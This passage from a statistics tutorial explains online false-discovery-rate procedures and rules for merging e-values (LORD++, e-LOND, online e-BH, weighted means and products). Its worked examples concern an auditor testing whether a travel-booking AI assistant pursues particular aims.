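where τ₁, τ₂, τ₃, … are the numbers of the earlier tests that led to a rejection. The term γ_t w₀ is this test's share of the starting wealth. Next comes its share of the payout for the first rejection, which is α − w₀. The remaining terms are its shares of the payouts for later rejections, each worth a full α. Because the weights add up to 1, the auditor can never spend more than the starting wealth and the payouts.

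With α = 0.1, w₀ = 0.05 and weights γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), or 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, the same four aims give these levels:

| Test | p-value | From the starting wealth | From the first rejection | From the second rejection | Level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.025 | – | – | 0.025 | reject |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | – | 0.033 | reject |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.0042 | 0.0083 | 0.05 | 0.0625 | keep |
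| 4 | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.0042 | 0.0167 | 0.023 | reject |

If the reward for the second rejection had been only 0.05, as in the original LORD, the fourth level would have been 0.015 and the auditor would not have rejected the last aim.

### Why LORD++ controls the FDR

The sum of the levels used so far estimates how many false rejections to expect if every aim is true. Dividing this sum by the number of rejections (or by 1 if there are none) estimates the share of rejections that are false, and LORD++ keeps this estimate at or below α at all times. In the example, the four levels add up to 0.144, so with three rejections the estimate is 4.8%.

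This also explains why the first rejection earns less than later ones. The divisor is 1 both before and after that rejection, so the auditor may spend no more than α in total until the second one. Starting with the second, each rejection raises the permitted total by α.

The proof that this limits the true FDR compares the real audit with an imaginary one in which the p-value of one true aim is 0 and all the others are unchanged. Let R′ be the total number of rejections in the imaginary audit. If the real audit rejects that aim, the rest of the two audits is the same, so R′ equals R. If the p-values are independent, R′ doesn't depend on the aim's real p-value, so the aim adds at most the expected value of α_t/R′ to the FDR. Under a monotone rule, an additional rejection never reduces the number of later rejections, so R′ is always at least R and the aim adds at most the expected value of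 α_t/R. Summing over all the true aims gives at most the expected value of the estimate, which is never more than α.

Alpha-investing isn't always monotone, and *SAFFRON* (2018) gives this as the reason the original version has a proof only for the mFDR. For example, an auditor who spends a larger share of the wealth just after each rejection may have less left for later tests than without the rejection. The half-wealth rule above is monotone, because a rejection leaves the auditor with more wealth than a failed test would, both immediately and at every later test. Under the theorem of Ramdas and colleagues, the auditor can therefore control the FDR at 10% by reducing the first payout from 0.1 to 0.01. This lowers the later levels to 0.048, 0.091 and 0.048, and the auditor still rejects the same three aims.

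### Running out of budget

An auditor who tests many of the assistant's aims will use up the wealth, which Ramdas and colleagues call "alpha-death". If none of the first 19 tests rejects its hypothesis, the twentieth LORD++ level is 0.00012, which requires an e-value of 8,400. Under alpha-investing with half the wealth at stake each time, the level would be 0.00000009, which requires an e-value of about 12 million.

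The auditor can still recover by collecting more evidence for each aim, because e-values grow by multiplication. If the assistant acts in line with an aim only half the time, the bet described earlier multiplies the e-value by a typical factor of 1.67 per choice. The auditor would then need about 7 choices to reject the aim in the first LORD++ test and about 18 in the twentieth. If the assistant acts in line with the aim 80% of the time, the auditor would need about 83 choices in the first test and about 200 in the twentieth, even with the best bet. One rejection in the twentieth test would bring the next test's level back to 0.025.

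The "quality preserving database", which *Generalized Alpha Investing* applies to public data, also requires researchers to contribute data in exchange for tests. Javanmard and Montanari describe an FWER version in which the number of samples researchers must add to test a new hypothesis depends on the size of the effect and the desired power. They note that all the samples must come from the same underlying distribution. A shared collection of transcripts would meet this condition only while the developer leaves the assistant unchanged.

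The results also depend on the weights. Ramdas and colleagues suggest w₀ = α/2 and weights proportional to log(max(t, 2))/(t × e^√(log t)), which Javanmard and Montanari derived for tests of normal means. These weights fall slowly, which suits streams of thousands of hypotheses, but the first one is only about 0.05. With them, the first level in the example would be 0.0025 and the auditor would reject none of the four aims. An auditor who expects a few dozen proposals should probably use weights that give the early tests more of the budget.

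SAFFRON saves budget by estimating how many of the hypotheses are true nulls. LORD++ deducts from the budget for every test as if all the nulls were true, which wastes budget when many are false. SAFFRON deducts only for tests with p-values above a chosen cutoff λ, and multiplies each deduction by 1/(1 − λ). ADDIS also ignores the largest p-values, which helps when true nulls tend to produce p-values close to 1. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) treats LORD, SAFFRON and ADDIS as three ways of estimating the share of rejections that are false. The R package onlineFDR, described in *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018), includes several of the LORD rules.

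### The order of the tests

Suppose the four p-values had arrived in the order 0.40, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01. The LORD++ levels would have been 0.025, 0.0083, 0.0042 and 0.0025, so the auditor would have rejected nothing, and the same is true of alpha-investing. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which uses all four p-values at once, rejects three aims in either order.

The auditor therefore has a reason to test the most doubtful aims first. This is legitimate if the order comes from earlier knowledge and not from the data used in the test. In simulations with 3,000 hypotheses, Javanmard and Montanari ordered the tests using a separate, noisy measurement of each effect. When false nulls were rare, this ordering increased LORD's power by up to 20% with the noisier measurement and up to 30% with the more precise one. LORD then had more power than an adaptive version of BH as long as false nulls made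 up less than about 15% of the list with the noisier measurement, or about 25% with the more precise one.

The same incentive can lead to abuse. An auditor could begin with ten aims that the assistant obviously lacks, such as booking every traveller on a flight to Oslo. After ten rejections, the next LORD++ level is 0.091 instead of 0.025. If the assistant has all of the next ten aims, and the evidence for each is independent, the probability of wrongly rejecting at least one is about 21%, compared with 4.5% if the auditor had tested only those ten. The FDR is still below 10%, because the ten easy rejections lower the proportion of rejections that are mistaken. (This example is invented, but it uses only the LORD++ formula.) A reader can detect such padding only if the auditor publishes every proposal, including the failures, in the order tested.

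An honest auditor can have the same problem after a run of correct rejections. Ramdas et al. call it "piggybacking", because earlier rejections make later ones easier. After 20 rejections in a row, LORD++ would test the next aim at a level of 0.095. Alpha-investing would test it at 0.51, and so could reject an aim with a p-value of 0.5, which is no evidence against it. If colleagues then start proposing aims that the assistant has, several false rejections may follow quickly, although the FDR over the whole audit stays below the limit.

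Ramdas and colleagues' remedy is to make older rejections count for less. In their "decaying memory" FDR, each rejection loses a fixed fraction of its weight with each new test, in both the numerator and the denominator of the false share. With a decay factor of 0.99, a rejection from 100 tests ago counts for about 37% of a new one. They adapted LORD++ to control this rate, again for independent p-values, and simulated 1,000 tests with mostly false nulls followed by 1,000 with mostly true ones. The adapted procedure greatly reduced the burst of false rejections after the change, with little loss of power.

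Decaying memory also lets an auditor who has exhausted the budget start again. The auditor stops testing until the combined weight of the old rejections falls below a cutoff, then resumes with a fresh budget. Ramdas and colleagues used a decay factor of 0.99 and a cutoff of 0.1 in a simulation with 1% false nulls. With those values, a single rejection takes about 230 steps to fade.

They developed this with internet companies in mind, which test new web designs continually and may not care about a mistake made last year. An auditor usually should care, because a goal wrongly ruled out last year may still be in the assistant. Forgetting old rejections makes more sense when the developer releases a new version of the assistant, since those rejections were about a different system.

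### Results on simulated and medical data

Javanmard and Montanari compared the procedures on 3,000 simulated hypotheses at α = 0.05, with false nulls arriving at random times. All of them kept the FDR below 5%. LORD did particularly well when few nulls were false. Alpha-investing lost power when many nulls were false, because its test levels come close to 1 after many rejections, and a single test that doesn't reject can then use up nearly all the wealth.

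They also tried the procedures on the medical records of 9,948 patients. The null hypothesis for each patient was that the patient would not develop diabetes, and a rejection would trigger a medical follow-up that could not be undone. They trained a model on 60% of the patients and used another 20% to turn its scores into p-values. They then tested the remaining 20% one at a time with a target FDR of 10%. The table gives averages over 20 random splits.

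| Procedure | Needs all p-values at once? | False share of rejections | Share of diabetes patients found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | no | 12.6% | 53.1% |
| Alpha-investing | no | 14.1% | 40.3% |
| Bonferroni | no | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| BH | yes | 12.1% | 54.8% |
| Adaptive BH, two versions | yes | 12.3% and 12.8% | 56.9% and 57.3% |

LORD found almost as many patients as BH without using the later p-values, and about three times as many as Bonferroni. But every procedure except Bonferroni exceeded the 10% target. One likely reason is that the researchers computed all the p-values from the same reference patients, which makes the p-values dependent, and did not adjust for that dependence. Also, the version of LORD they used, which bases its levels on the wealth at the last rejection, is not always monotone, so their FDR theorem doesn't directly cover it.

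Another simulation by Javanmard and Montanari shows how far the false share of rejections in a single run can depart from its average. With 100 false nulls followed by 900 true ones, alpha-investing kept the FDR below 5%, but more than 15% of the rejections were false in about 13% of runs. They propose a stricter version of LORD that stops testing once failed tests have used up a set budget, about 0.053 in their example. When between 0.5% and 4% of the nulls were false, the false share reached 15% at any point in at most 2.8% of runs, and the procedure still found 64% to 70% of the false nulls. An audit that uses this version may end while colleagues still have aims to propose.

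### Fresh evidence for every aim

The mFDR bound requires that each true aim have a probability of at most α_j of being rejected in its test, given all the earlier decisions. The FDR bound on LORD++ requires the p-values of the true aims to be independent of one another and of all the other p-values.

An auditor can meet the mFDR condition by running new bookings for every aim, each in an empty context. This may not be enough for the FDR bound if earlier results influence which aims colleagues propose next, which Javanmard and Montanari list as one source of dependence. For example, a rejection may prompt colleagues to suggest ten related aims, all of which the assistant has. The proof assumes that an additional rejection only makes it easier to reject in later tests, but here it also changes which aims are tested.

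*Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* points out that LORD's FDR bound holds at times fixed in advance. An auditor who stops when the list of rejections looks convincing needs a different procedure, such as SupLORD, which the paper introduces as the first with any FDR control at such stopping times.

Reusing transcripts breaks the conditions more seriously. Suppose colleagues propose 100 slightly different versions of one aim, all true of the assistant, and the auditor tests them on the same bookings. In the extreme case, all 100 p-values are equal. With the alpha-investing rule above, the auditor rejects the first version with probability 4.3%. When that happens, the auditor also rejects the other 99, because every rejection raises the next level. The expected number of false rejections is 4.3, so the mFDR is 4.3/(4.3 + 0.9), or 83%, instead of the guaranteed 10%. The FDR is only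 4.3%, because the false rejections all occur in the same 4.3% of audits.

Positive dependence like this is less of a threat to the FDR. According to *e-GAI* (2025), Fisher proved in 2024 that LORD++ and SAFFRON control the FDR under the positive dependence condition that Benjamini and Yekutieli used for BH. The result doesn't cover negative dependence, as in the earlier distant hotel example. Javanmard and Montanari offer a version of LORD that allows arbitrary dependence, but it uses lower test levels.

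No correction for dependence helps if the auditor got the aim from the same transcripts used to test it. An auditor may notice that the assistant booked late flights on six trips out of ten and then propose the aim "avoids late flights". The p-value for this aim on those ten trips is invalid even if the auditor tests no other aim, because the auditor chose it after seeing that six of the trips violated it. The auditor has to test the aim on new trips.

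## New hypotheses tested on shared data: online procedures with e-values

The procedures in the last section need new bookings for every aim, and the auditor can't always get them. The developer may have withdrawn the version under audit, or the only evidence may be a few months of customer bookings. The auditor then has to test each new aim on transcripts already used to test earlier ones.

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, designed a procedure called e-LOND for this situation. The auditor fixes weights γ₁, γ₂, γ₃, … that add up to at most 1, and rejects hypothesis t if

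E_t ≥ 1/(αγ_t(R + 1)),

where R is the number of earlier rejections. Until the first rejection this is the same as alpha-spending. After that, each rejection lowers the thresholds for all later tests.

Suppose colleagues propose five aims and α = 0.1. With the weights γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), the threshold is 10t(t + 1)/(R + 1). The table shows the results when the five e-values arrive in one order and in the reverse order.

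| Test | e-value | Threshold | Decision | e-value, reverse order | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | reject | 130 | 20 | reject |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | reject | 80 | 30 | reject |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | keep | 15 | 40 | keep |
| 4 | 80 | 66.7 | reject | 40 | 66.7 | keep |
| 5 | 130 | 75 | reject | 25 | 100 | keep |

The auditor rejects four aims in the first order and two in the second. Alpha-spending would have rejected only one in the first order.

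### Why shared transcripts do no harm

Suppose the auditor rejects aim t, and the assistant has it. The list now contains at least R + 1 rejections, where R is the number before this test, so the mistake adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share. By the rejection rule, 1/(R + 1) is at most αγ_tE_t. The false share is therefore at most the sum of αγ_tE_t over all the true nulls. Each of their e-values has an expected value of at most 1, so

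FDR ≤ α × (sum of the true nulls' weights) ≤ α.

As with e-BH, the proof only requires adding expected values, so the e-values may depend on each other in any way. In the earlier case of 100 versions of one aim, all true of the assistant and all tested on the same bookings, alpha-investing had a modified FDR of 83%. With e-LOND, the auditor makes a false rejection only if the shared e-value reaches the first threshold, 20, which happens in at most 5% of audits.

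The bound in the proof also does not depend on when the auditor looks at the list. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) uses this to show that e-LOND keeps the SupFDR, the expected value of the largest false share the list ever has, at or below α. The auditor may therefore stop taking proposals at any time, for any reason found in the results, which LORD++ does not allow. A mistaken first rejection makes the false share 100%, so with α = 0.1 it happens in at most 10% of audits. By Markov's inequality, the false share reaches one half at some point in at most 20% of audits.

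Controlling the FDR at every stopping time is a weaker guarantee than controlling the SupFDR. Fischer and colleagues show that it only bounds the SupFDR by α(1 + log(1/α)), which is 33% for α = 0.1.

e-LOND provides these guarantees but recovers slowly from a run of failed tests. With the settings used earlier, if the auditor's first rejection comes in the twentieth test, the threshold for the next test is an e-value of about 40 under LORD++ and 2,310 under e-LOND. Even with the best bet, reaching the higher threshold takes about eight more choices for an assistant that honours the aim only half the time, and roughly 90 more for one that honours it 80% of the time.

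### What order and waiting are worth

The reverse order does worse because the weights fall quickly. The e-values of 130 and 80 pass the two easiest tests by a wide margin, and the thresholds are then too high for those of 40 and 25. If the auditor knows there will be five proposals and gives each a weight of 1/5, the threshold is instead 50/(R + 1). The auditor then rejects four aims in the reverse order and only two in the first, because strong evidence at the start lowers all later thresholds.

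Equal weights are often better for an audit of limited size. With a maximum of forty proposals, they give a threshold of 400 until the first rejection, whereas the falling weights give a threshold above 400 from the sixth test onwards.

With shared transcripts, the auditor could compute all five e-values privately and then choose the most favourable order. The proof would then fail, because the weight of each aim would depend on its e-value. The order has to come from something other than the transcripts, such as the dates of the proposals.

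An auditor who waits for all five e-values can use e-BH, whose threshold for k rejections is 50/k. The smallest e-value, 15, is above the fifth threshold of 10, so the auditor rejects all five aims. e-LOND with the falling weights could not reject all five in any order, because even if the auditor has rejected every earlier aim, the threshold for test t is 10(t + 1), which is never below 20. Waiting therefore gains one rejection over the better order and three over the worse one, but the developer gets no results until the fifth test.

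The auditor must also fix the size of the batch in advance. Suppose the assistant has two aims with independent e-values. The first e-value is 10 with probability 10% and otherwise 0, and the second is 20 with probability 5% and otherwise 0. An auditor who applies e-BH to the first aim alone, and adds the second only if there was no rejection, makes a false rejection in 10% + 90% × 5% = 14.5% of such audits.

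### Rejecting an aim that was first kept

Fischer and colleagues' online e-BH is a compromise between deciding on each aim immediately and waiting to decide. After each test, the auditor finds the largest k for which at least k of the aims tested so far satisfy E_i ≥ 1/(kαγ_i), and rejects those aims. An aim that isn't rejected at first can be rejected later, when other rejections have raised k. Since k never falls, rejections are never reversed, whereas reapplying plain e-BH after each new proposal can reverse them.

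In the five-aim example, online e-BH makes the same decisions as e-LOND in both orders. But suppose the reverse order continues with two more aims, with e-values of 90 and 120. The table gives the thresholds for five rejections.

| Test | e-value | Threshold if k = 5 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 80 | 12 | yes |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | no |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | yes |
| 5 | 25 | 60 | no |
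| 6 | 90 | 84 | yes |
| 7 | 120 | 112 | yes |

After the sixth test, the list still has two rejections. The seventh test brings the total to five, including the fourth aim, which the auditor had not rejected three tests earlier. e-LOND would have required e-values of 140 and 187 to reject in the last two tests, so its list would have stayed at two rejections.

Online e-BH never rejects fewer hypotheses than e-LOND with the same weights, and it also controls the SupFDR under arbitrary dependence. With a weight of 1/K for each of K hypotheses, it becomes ordinary e-BH. In simulations by Fischer and colleagues, its gain over e-LOND was substantial when the evidence against the false nulls was weak and somewhat smaller when it was strong.

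They argue that late rejections are harmless in most applications, because people act on rejections and usually change nothing when a test fails to reject. That is true of a company testing web designs, but less true of a developer who released the travel assistant because the auditor had not rejected the aim of protecting personal data. For such cases, they describe a version in which a decision to keep an aim becomes final at an agreed deadline.

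### Closed and donation e-LOND

The FDR bound for e-LOND is α times the total weight of the true nulls, so the weight given to false nulls is wasted. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) recovers some of this weight in two ways. Both methods decide each test immediately, control the SupFDR under arbitrary dependence, and never reject fewer hypotheses than e-LOND (for the closed version, provided the weights never increase).

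Donation e-LOND lowers the threshold for a new hypothesis by using some of the evidence from earlier ones. It can take up to 1 from each earlier e-value, and the donation is this amount multiplied by the earlier hypothesis's weight. If the earlier hypothesis was rejected, only the part of its e-value not needed for that rejection can be donated. The new hypothesis's threshold falls by the sum of the donations divided by its own weight. The donations can add at most the weights of the false nulls to the true nulls' total, which equals the unused part of the budget.

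Closed e-LOND adapts the idea behind closed e-BH. For every set S of aims tested so far, the auditor computes a weighted sum of e-values in which the first member of S gets weight γ₁, the second γ₂ and so on. The auditor may reject if, for every S, the share of the list that belongs to S is at most α times this sum. An aim's weight now depends on its position within S, so if the assistant has only one of the aims, that aim gets the largest weight even if it was the fifth to arrive.

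For the first order of the five e-values, the thresholds are:

| Test | e-value | e-LOND | Donation e-LOND | Closed e-LOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 27 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 32 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 80 | 66.7 | 51.7 | 5 |
| 5 | 130 | 75 | 51 | 4 |

Donation e-LOND makes the same decisions as e-LOND in this example, in both the original and the reverse order. Closed e-LOND rejects all five goal hypotheses in either order, as many as e-BH rejects after waiting for all the e-values.

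Like closed e-BH, both methods can reject an aim without any evidence against it. With these weights and α = 0.1, the closed threshold falls to 1 after 19 well-supported rejections. The donation threshold reaches zero after ten rejections with large enough e-values, so the auditor would reject the eleventh aim whatever the assistant did. An auditor can prevent this by also requiring an aim's own e-value to be at least, say, 10 before rejecting it. The guarantee still holds because it also covers shorter lists built in this way.

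### Budgets that depend on earlier results

*e-GAI* carries alpha-investing over to e-values. The auditor starts with a budget of α, and a test at level α_t, which has the threshold 1/α_t, costs α_t/(R + 1). In the main procedure, e-LORD, the auditor spends a share ω_t of the remaining budget on each test:

α_t = ω_t × (remaining budget) × (R + 1).

A rejection doesn't refill the budget as it does in LORD++, but the same amount of budget then gives a higher test level. If the auditor fixes all the shares in advance, e-LORD is e-LOND with a particular choice of weights, so any gain over e-LOND comes from adjusting the shares to the results. The suggested rule raises the share after a failed test and lowers it after a rejection, which the paper describes as risk aversion. For example, with α = 0.1 and a first share of 0.2, the first threshold is 50. With the paper's settings, a failed test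 raises the share to 0.3 and the next threshold is about 42, while rejecting the aim lowers the share to 0.1 and the next threshold is 62.5.

This flexibility requires a stronger condition on the e-values. In e-LOND, test t always uses αγ_t of the total α, so it is enough for a true null's e-value to have an expected value of at most 1 overall. In e-LORD, the amount used depends on earlier decisions, so the expected value must be at most 1 given any possible record of those decisions. E-values computed from shared transcripts can easily violate this condition. Suppose the assistant has two aims whose e-values on the same transcripts are both 50 with probability 2% and both 0 otherwise. Each e-value is valid because its expected value is 1. But once the auditor has rejected the first aim, the expected value of the second e-value is 50.

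e-LORD is therefore not a substitute for e-LOND when aims share data. It is better suited to the setting of the last section, with new bookings and an empty context for every aim, where it needs neither independence nor the monotone levels that LORD++ requires. A variant called e-SAFFRON also saves budget by not charging for tests that yield an e-value above a chosen cutoff, 10 by default, though it starts with a slightly smaller budget.

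### Comparisons on simulated and real data

Xu and Ramdas simulated 1,000 hypotheses with 200 observations each, and let each test depend on those up to L places away. They compared e-LOND with LORD*, a version of LORD that ignores the results of any test known to depend on the current one. Over 500 runs at α = 0.3, LORD* lost power as L grew, and e-LOND overtook it at L = 250 with a strong signal and at L = 150 with a weaker one. When an auditor tests every aim on the same transcripts, all the tests depend on each other, so LORD* has no earlier results to use. Xu and Ramdas also found that e-LOND always had more power than r-LOND, its counterpart for p-values under arbitrary dependence. That comparison probably favours e-LOND, because sequential p-values for such data usually come from e-values.

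In another experiment they selected drug candidates likely to bind to an HIV protein, and e-LOND had the least power of the methods tested. The e-values were almost always zero or slightly below e-LOND's threshold. A randomised version did best. It draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if the e-value is at least U times the threshold, so an e-value of 15 against a threshold of 40 leads to rejection with probability 37.5%. This keeps the FDR guarantee, but two auditors with identical evidence could reject different hypotheses, which would be hard to explain to a developer.

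Two of the papers use records of taxi demand in New York. The null hypothesis for each period is that demand is normal, and a few events, such as the marathon and a snowstorm, mark periods known to be unusual. In the *e-GAI* experiment, with α = 0.1, e-LORD made 47 rejections, 4 of them outside the marked periods. e-SAFFRON made 46, also with 4 outside, and e-LOND made 33, with 2 outside. Xu and colleagues counted only rejections inside the marked periods and found 8 for e-LOND, 10 for closed e-LOND and 16 for donation e-LOND. The two experiments were set up differently, so their counts are not comparable. Demand can also be unusual outside the marked periods, so a rejection there is not necessarily false.

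In Xu and colleagues' simulations with 200 hypotheses, both new versions had more power than e-LOND, and closed e-LOND gained the most when many nulls were false. On a stream of 3,000 hypotheses, closed e-LOND took around an hour, while donation e-LOND took milliseconds. Computing time is unlikely to matter for an audit with a few hundred aims.

### Hypotheses suggested by the transcripts

e-LOND allows any dependence between e-values, but every true null must still have an e-value with an expected value of at most 1. An e-value computed on the data that suggested the hypothesis has no such guarantee. Suppose the assistant honours each of 100 independent aims at a rate of exactly 90%. A language model reads ten transcripts that bear on all of them and proposes the aim with the most violations. With the bet used for the travel policy, the e-value of the proposed aim has an expected value of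 about 71. It reaches the threshold of 20 in about 15% of audits, compared with 0.16% for an aim chosen beforehand. e-LOND can't correct for this, because it counts one test and not the 100 aims that the model looked through.

People make the same mistake, but a language model can read every transcript and propose hypotheses faster than anyone can check them. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) reports a simple experiment in which it was trivially easy to generate conflicting yet plausible hypotheses from a single dataset. The auditor cannot apply a correction afterwards, because nobody knows how many hypotheses the model would have proposed.

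Hiding the transcripts from the model is not enough if the model learns the auditor's decisions. Suppose the auditor tests aim A on ten transcripts. If the auditor rejects A, the model proposes a reworded version of it; otherwise, the model proposes an unrelated aim B. If the assistant has both aims, honours each exactly 90% of the time and violates them independently, the e-value for the model's proposal has an expected value of 1.62 on the same transcripts.

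One remedy is to test the proposal on fresh data. Ten trips with six late flights suggested the earlier aim "avoids late flights", and the e-value on those trips is 1,488. The auditor discards that e-value and looks at ten new trips. If the assistant booked a late flight on only one of them, the e-value is 0.025 and the aim stays. The fresh data can also be transcripts that the auditor set aside at the start, as long as neither the model nor anyone advising it has learned anything from them.

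In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built this rule into POPPER, a system in which language-model agents design and run tests of a scientific hypothesis. The agents may choose each test using earlier results and descriptions of the available datasets, but not the contents of the data the test will use. POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values. In one example, the null was that the gene ZAP70 does not regulate production of an immune protein. The product was 0.5 after the first test, 2.67 after the second and 30.8 after the fourth (the third produced no p-value), so the null could be rejected at the 5% level. Huang and colleagues also assume that the agents' training is independent of the data. In an audit, this would rule out a model trained on the same transcripts.

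*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), a study of how to work out the meanings of words in an invented language, uses a similar safeguard. When no existing hypothesis fits a word, a language model reads the log of observations and proposes up to five rules. A script discards those that contradict the log, and any that remain must pass four new tests registered in advance.

The other remedy is to fix a library of hypotheses, with their behaviour models and bets, before anyone reads the transcripts. The model may then read everything and pick any of the hypotheses, because the auditor corrects for the whole library. By the argument behind e-BH, the FDR is at most α if each of the S chosen hypotheses has an e-value of at least K/(Sα), where K is the size of the library. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) points out that the analogous result for p-values is false.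 With 100 hypotheses in the library and α = 0.1, a single chosen hypothesis needs an e-value of at least 1,000, and five need at least 200 each. If "avoids late flights" was in the library, its e-value of 1,488 on the original ten trips is enough to reject it.

For an assistant that honours an aim half the time, multiplying the threshold by 100 requires about nine more choices, and a library of a million entries requires about 27 more. A fresh test of one aim needs only about six choices to reach an e-value of 20. If the auditor can still run the assistant, collecting fresh data usually takes fewer choices. A library is more useful when no more transcripts can be collected. A language model can write the library too, provided it does so before reading the transcripts.

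## Several test batteries on one system: rules for merging e-values

In the earlier sections each aim had a single e-value, but a team may test the same aim in several ways. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the travel assistant protects the traveller's personal data in at least 90% of the choices where that data is at stake. The team runs three test batteries, each a set of situations put to the assistant. The first asks the assistant which of two actions it would take, the second has it make bookings with working tools, and the third consists of long conversations in which a vendor keeps asking for the data. The e-values are 8, 5 and 0.5. None reaches 20, so the auditor would like to merge them, which means combining them into one valid e-value.

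| Rule | Calculation | Merged e-value | When it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (8 + 5 + 0.5)/3 | 4.5 | always |
| Average of pairwise products | (40 + 4 + 2.5)/3 | 15.5 | if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones, or if no two are positively correlated |
| Product | 8 × 5 × 0.5 | 20 | if each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones |

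All three e-values must test the same hypothesis. Suppose an assistant protects the data in 98% of the stated choices, 98% of the bookings and 74% of the long conversations. If the aim is defined as an average rate of at least 90% across the three settings, the assistant has the aim, but the long conversations will tend to produce a large e-value against it. The auditor can avoid this by defining the aim as a rate of at least 90% in each setting. Each battery then gives a valid e-value against the aim, and a rejection means that the assistant falls short in at least one setting.

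### Why the mean is always valid

The expected value of the mean is a third of the sum of the three expected values. If the assistant has the aim, each of the three is at most 1, so the mean's expected value is also at most 1. This holds however the batteries depend on each other. It also holds for a weighted mean if the weights add up to 1 and the auditor fixes them in advance. In betting terms, the auditor splits one dollar among three contracts. Vovk and Wang suggest the weighted mean for several analyses of a single public dataset, so it would also suit three graders who score the same transcripts.

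They also show that no rule that treats the batteries alike can do better in any useful case. Suppose a rule turns 8, 5 and 0.5 into 6. Suppose also that the assistant has the aim, and that the three e-values are 8, 5 and 0.5 in random order with probability 1/4.5 and all 0 otherwise. Each battery's e-value averages 4.5 in the first case, so its expected value is 4.5 × 1/4.5 = 1, and all three are valid. But the rule gives 6 with probability 1/4.5, so its result has an expected value of at least 1.33. The same construction rules out any result above 4.5.

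Wang (2025), in *The only admissible way of merging arbitrary e-values*, extends this to rules that treat the batteries differently. Under arbitrary dependence, every valid rule F satisfies

F(E₁, E₂, E₃) ≤ 1 + w₁(E₁ − 1) + w₂(E₂ − 1) + w₃(E₃ − 1)

for some nonnegative weights that add up to at most 1. The right-hand side is a weighted mean of the three e-values and the constant 1, which represents money the auditor doesn't bet. These weighted means are therefore the only admissible rules, meaning the only ones that no other valid rule improves on.

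Wang's proof relies on optimal transport, a theory that can find the worst possible dependence between random quantities. Clerico (2025), in *A simple geometric proof for the characterisation of e-merging functions*, gives a shorter argument. For any finite list of possible results for the three batteries, with probabilities that give each battery an average e-value of exactly 1, the e-values are valid, so the merged values must average at most 1. The smallest concave function on or above F is therefore at most 1 at the point (1, 1, 1). This concave function lies on or below some plane that has height 1 at that point, and the plane's slopes are the weights. They can't be negative or add up to more than 1, because F is never negative. Clerico's proof also covers rules in which a larger e-value can lower the merged result, so allowing such rules brings no improvement.

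The theorem implies that an auditor cannot validly report the largest e-value, 8, as the merged e-value. Dividing it by the number of batteries, as in Bonferroni's correction, gives a valid e-value of 2.7, but this method can never give more than the mean of the batteries' e-values.

Taking the mean weakens the evidence when only one battery detects a problem. If six batteries give e-values of 240, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, their mean is 245/6, or about 41. On a list of ten aims at α = 0.1, e-BH could reject an aim with an e-value of 240 even if it rejected no others, but it could reject an aim with an e-value of 41 only as one of at least three rejections. To bring the mean back up to about 240, the battery that detected the problem would need about four more choices from an assistant that honours the aim half the time, or about 40 more from one that honours it 80% of the time.

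An auditor who expects one battery to be the most revealing could give it half the weight and each of the others a tenth. The merged e-value would then be 120.5 if that battery produced the 240, and 24.9 if another did.

### When the auditor may multiply

Multiplying e-values requires that, if the assistant has the aim, each e-value has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the earlier ones were. Statisticians call such e-values sequential. Their product is valid because multiplying by the next e-value can't raise the expected value. The auditor could multiply the factors for single choices within one battery for the same reason.

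The average of pairwise products is valid under the same condition, because leaving out a battery means not betting on it. Such averages are U-statistics. With three batteries, the auditor can average the three e-values, average the three pairwise products, or use the product of all three.

The pairwise average is also valid in some cases where the full product isn't. Wang notes that pairwise products are valid whenever no two e-values are positively correlated, because the expected value of a product of two e-values is the product of their expected values plus their covariance. A product of three can be invalid even under this condition. Suppose the first two e-values are each 2 or 0 with equal probability, independently, and the third is 2 if the first two are equal and 0 otherwise. Any two of them are independent, so each pairwise product has an expected value of 1. But the product of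 all three is 8 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is 2.

Vovk and Wang prove that when independent e-values are all at least 1, no valid merging rule whose result rises with the e-values can give a larger result than their product. When some e-values are below 1, another rule can exceed the product. If the long conversations had produced an e-value of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the product would be 8 and the pairwise average 14.2. If they had produced 0, the product would be 0 however strong the other evidence was, while the pairwise average would still be 13.3.

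The auditor has to choose the merging rule before seeing the results, since the largest of several merged e-values need not be an e-value. An auditor who can't decide could average the merged e-values from the different rules.

### Betting part of the capital

Between the caution of the mean and the risk of the product there are many other rules. Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, describe them all with one scheme. The auditor starts with one dollar. Before each battery, the auditor stakes a fraction s of the current capital and keeps the rest, so an e-value of E multiplies the capital by

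1 − s + sE.

This factor is a weighted mean of 1 and E, so its expected value given the earlier results is at most 1. The fraction may depend on the e-values so far but not on the next one. The final capital is therefore a valid e-value, and so is the capital after whichever battery an auditor decides to stop.

| Strategy | After 8 | After 5 | After 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake everything (product) | 8 | 40 | 20 |
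| Stake everything until the capital reaches 20 | 8 | 40 | 40 |
| Stake half each time | 4.5 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Stake a third of the original dollar each time (mean) | 3.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

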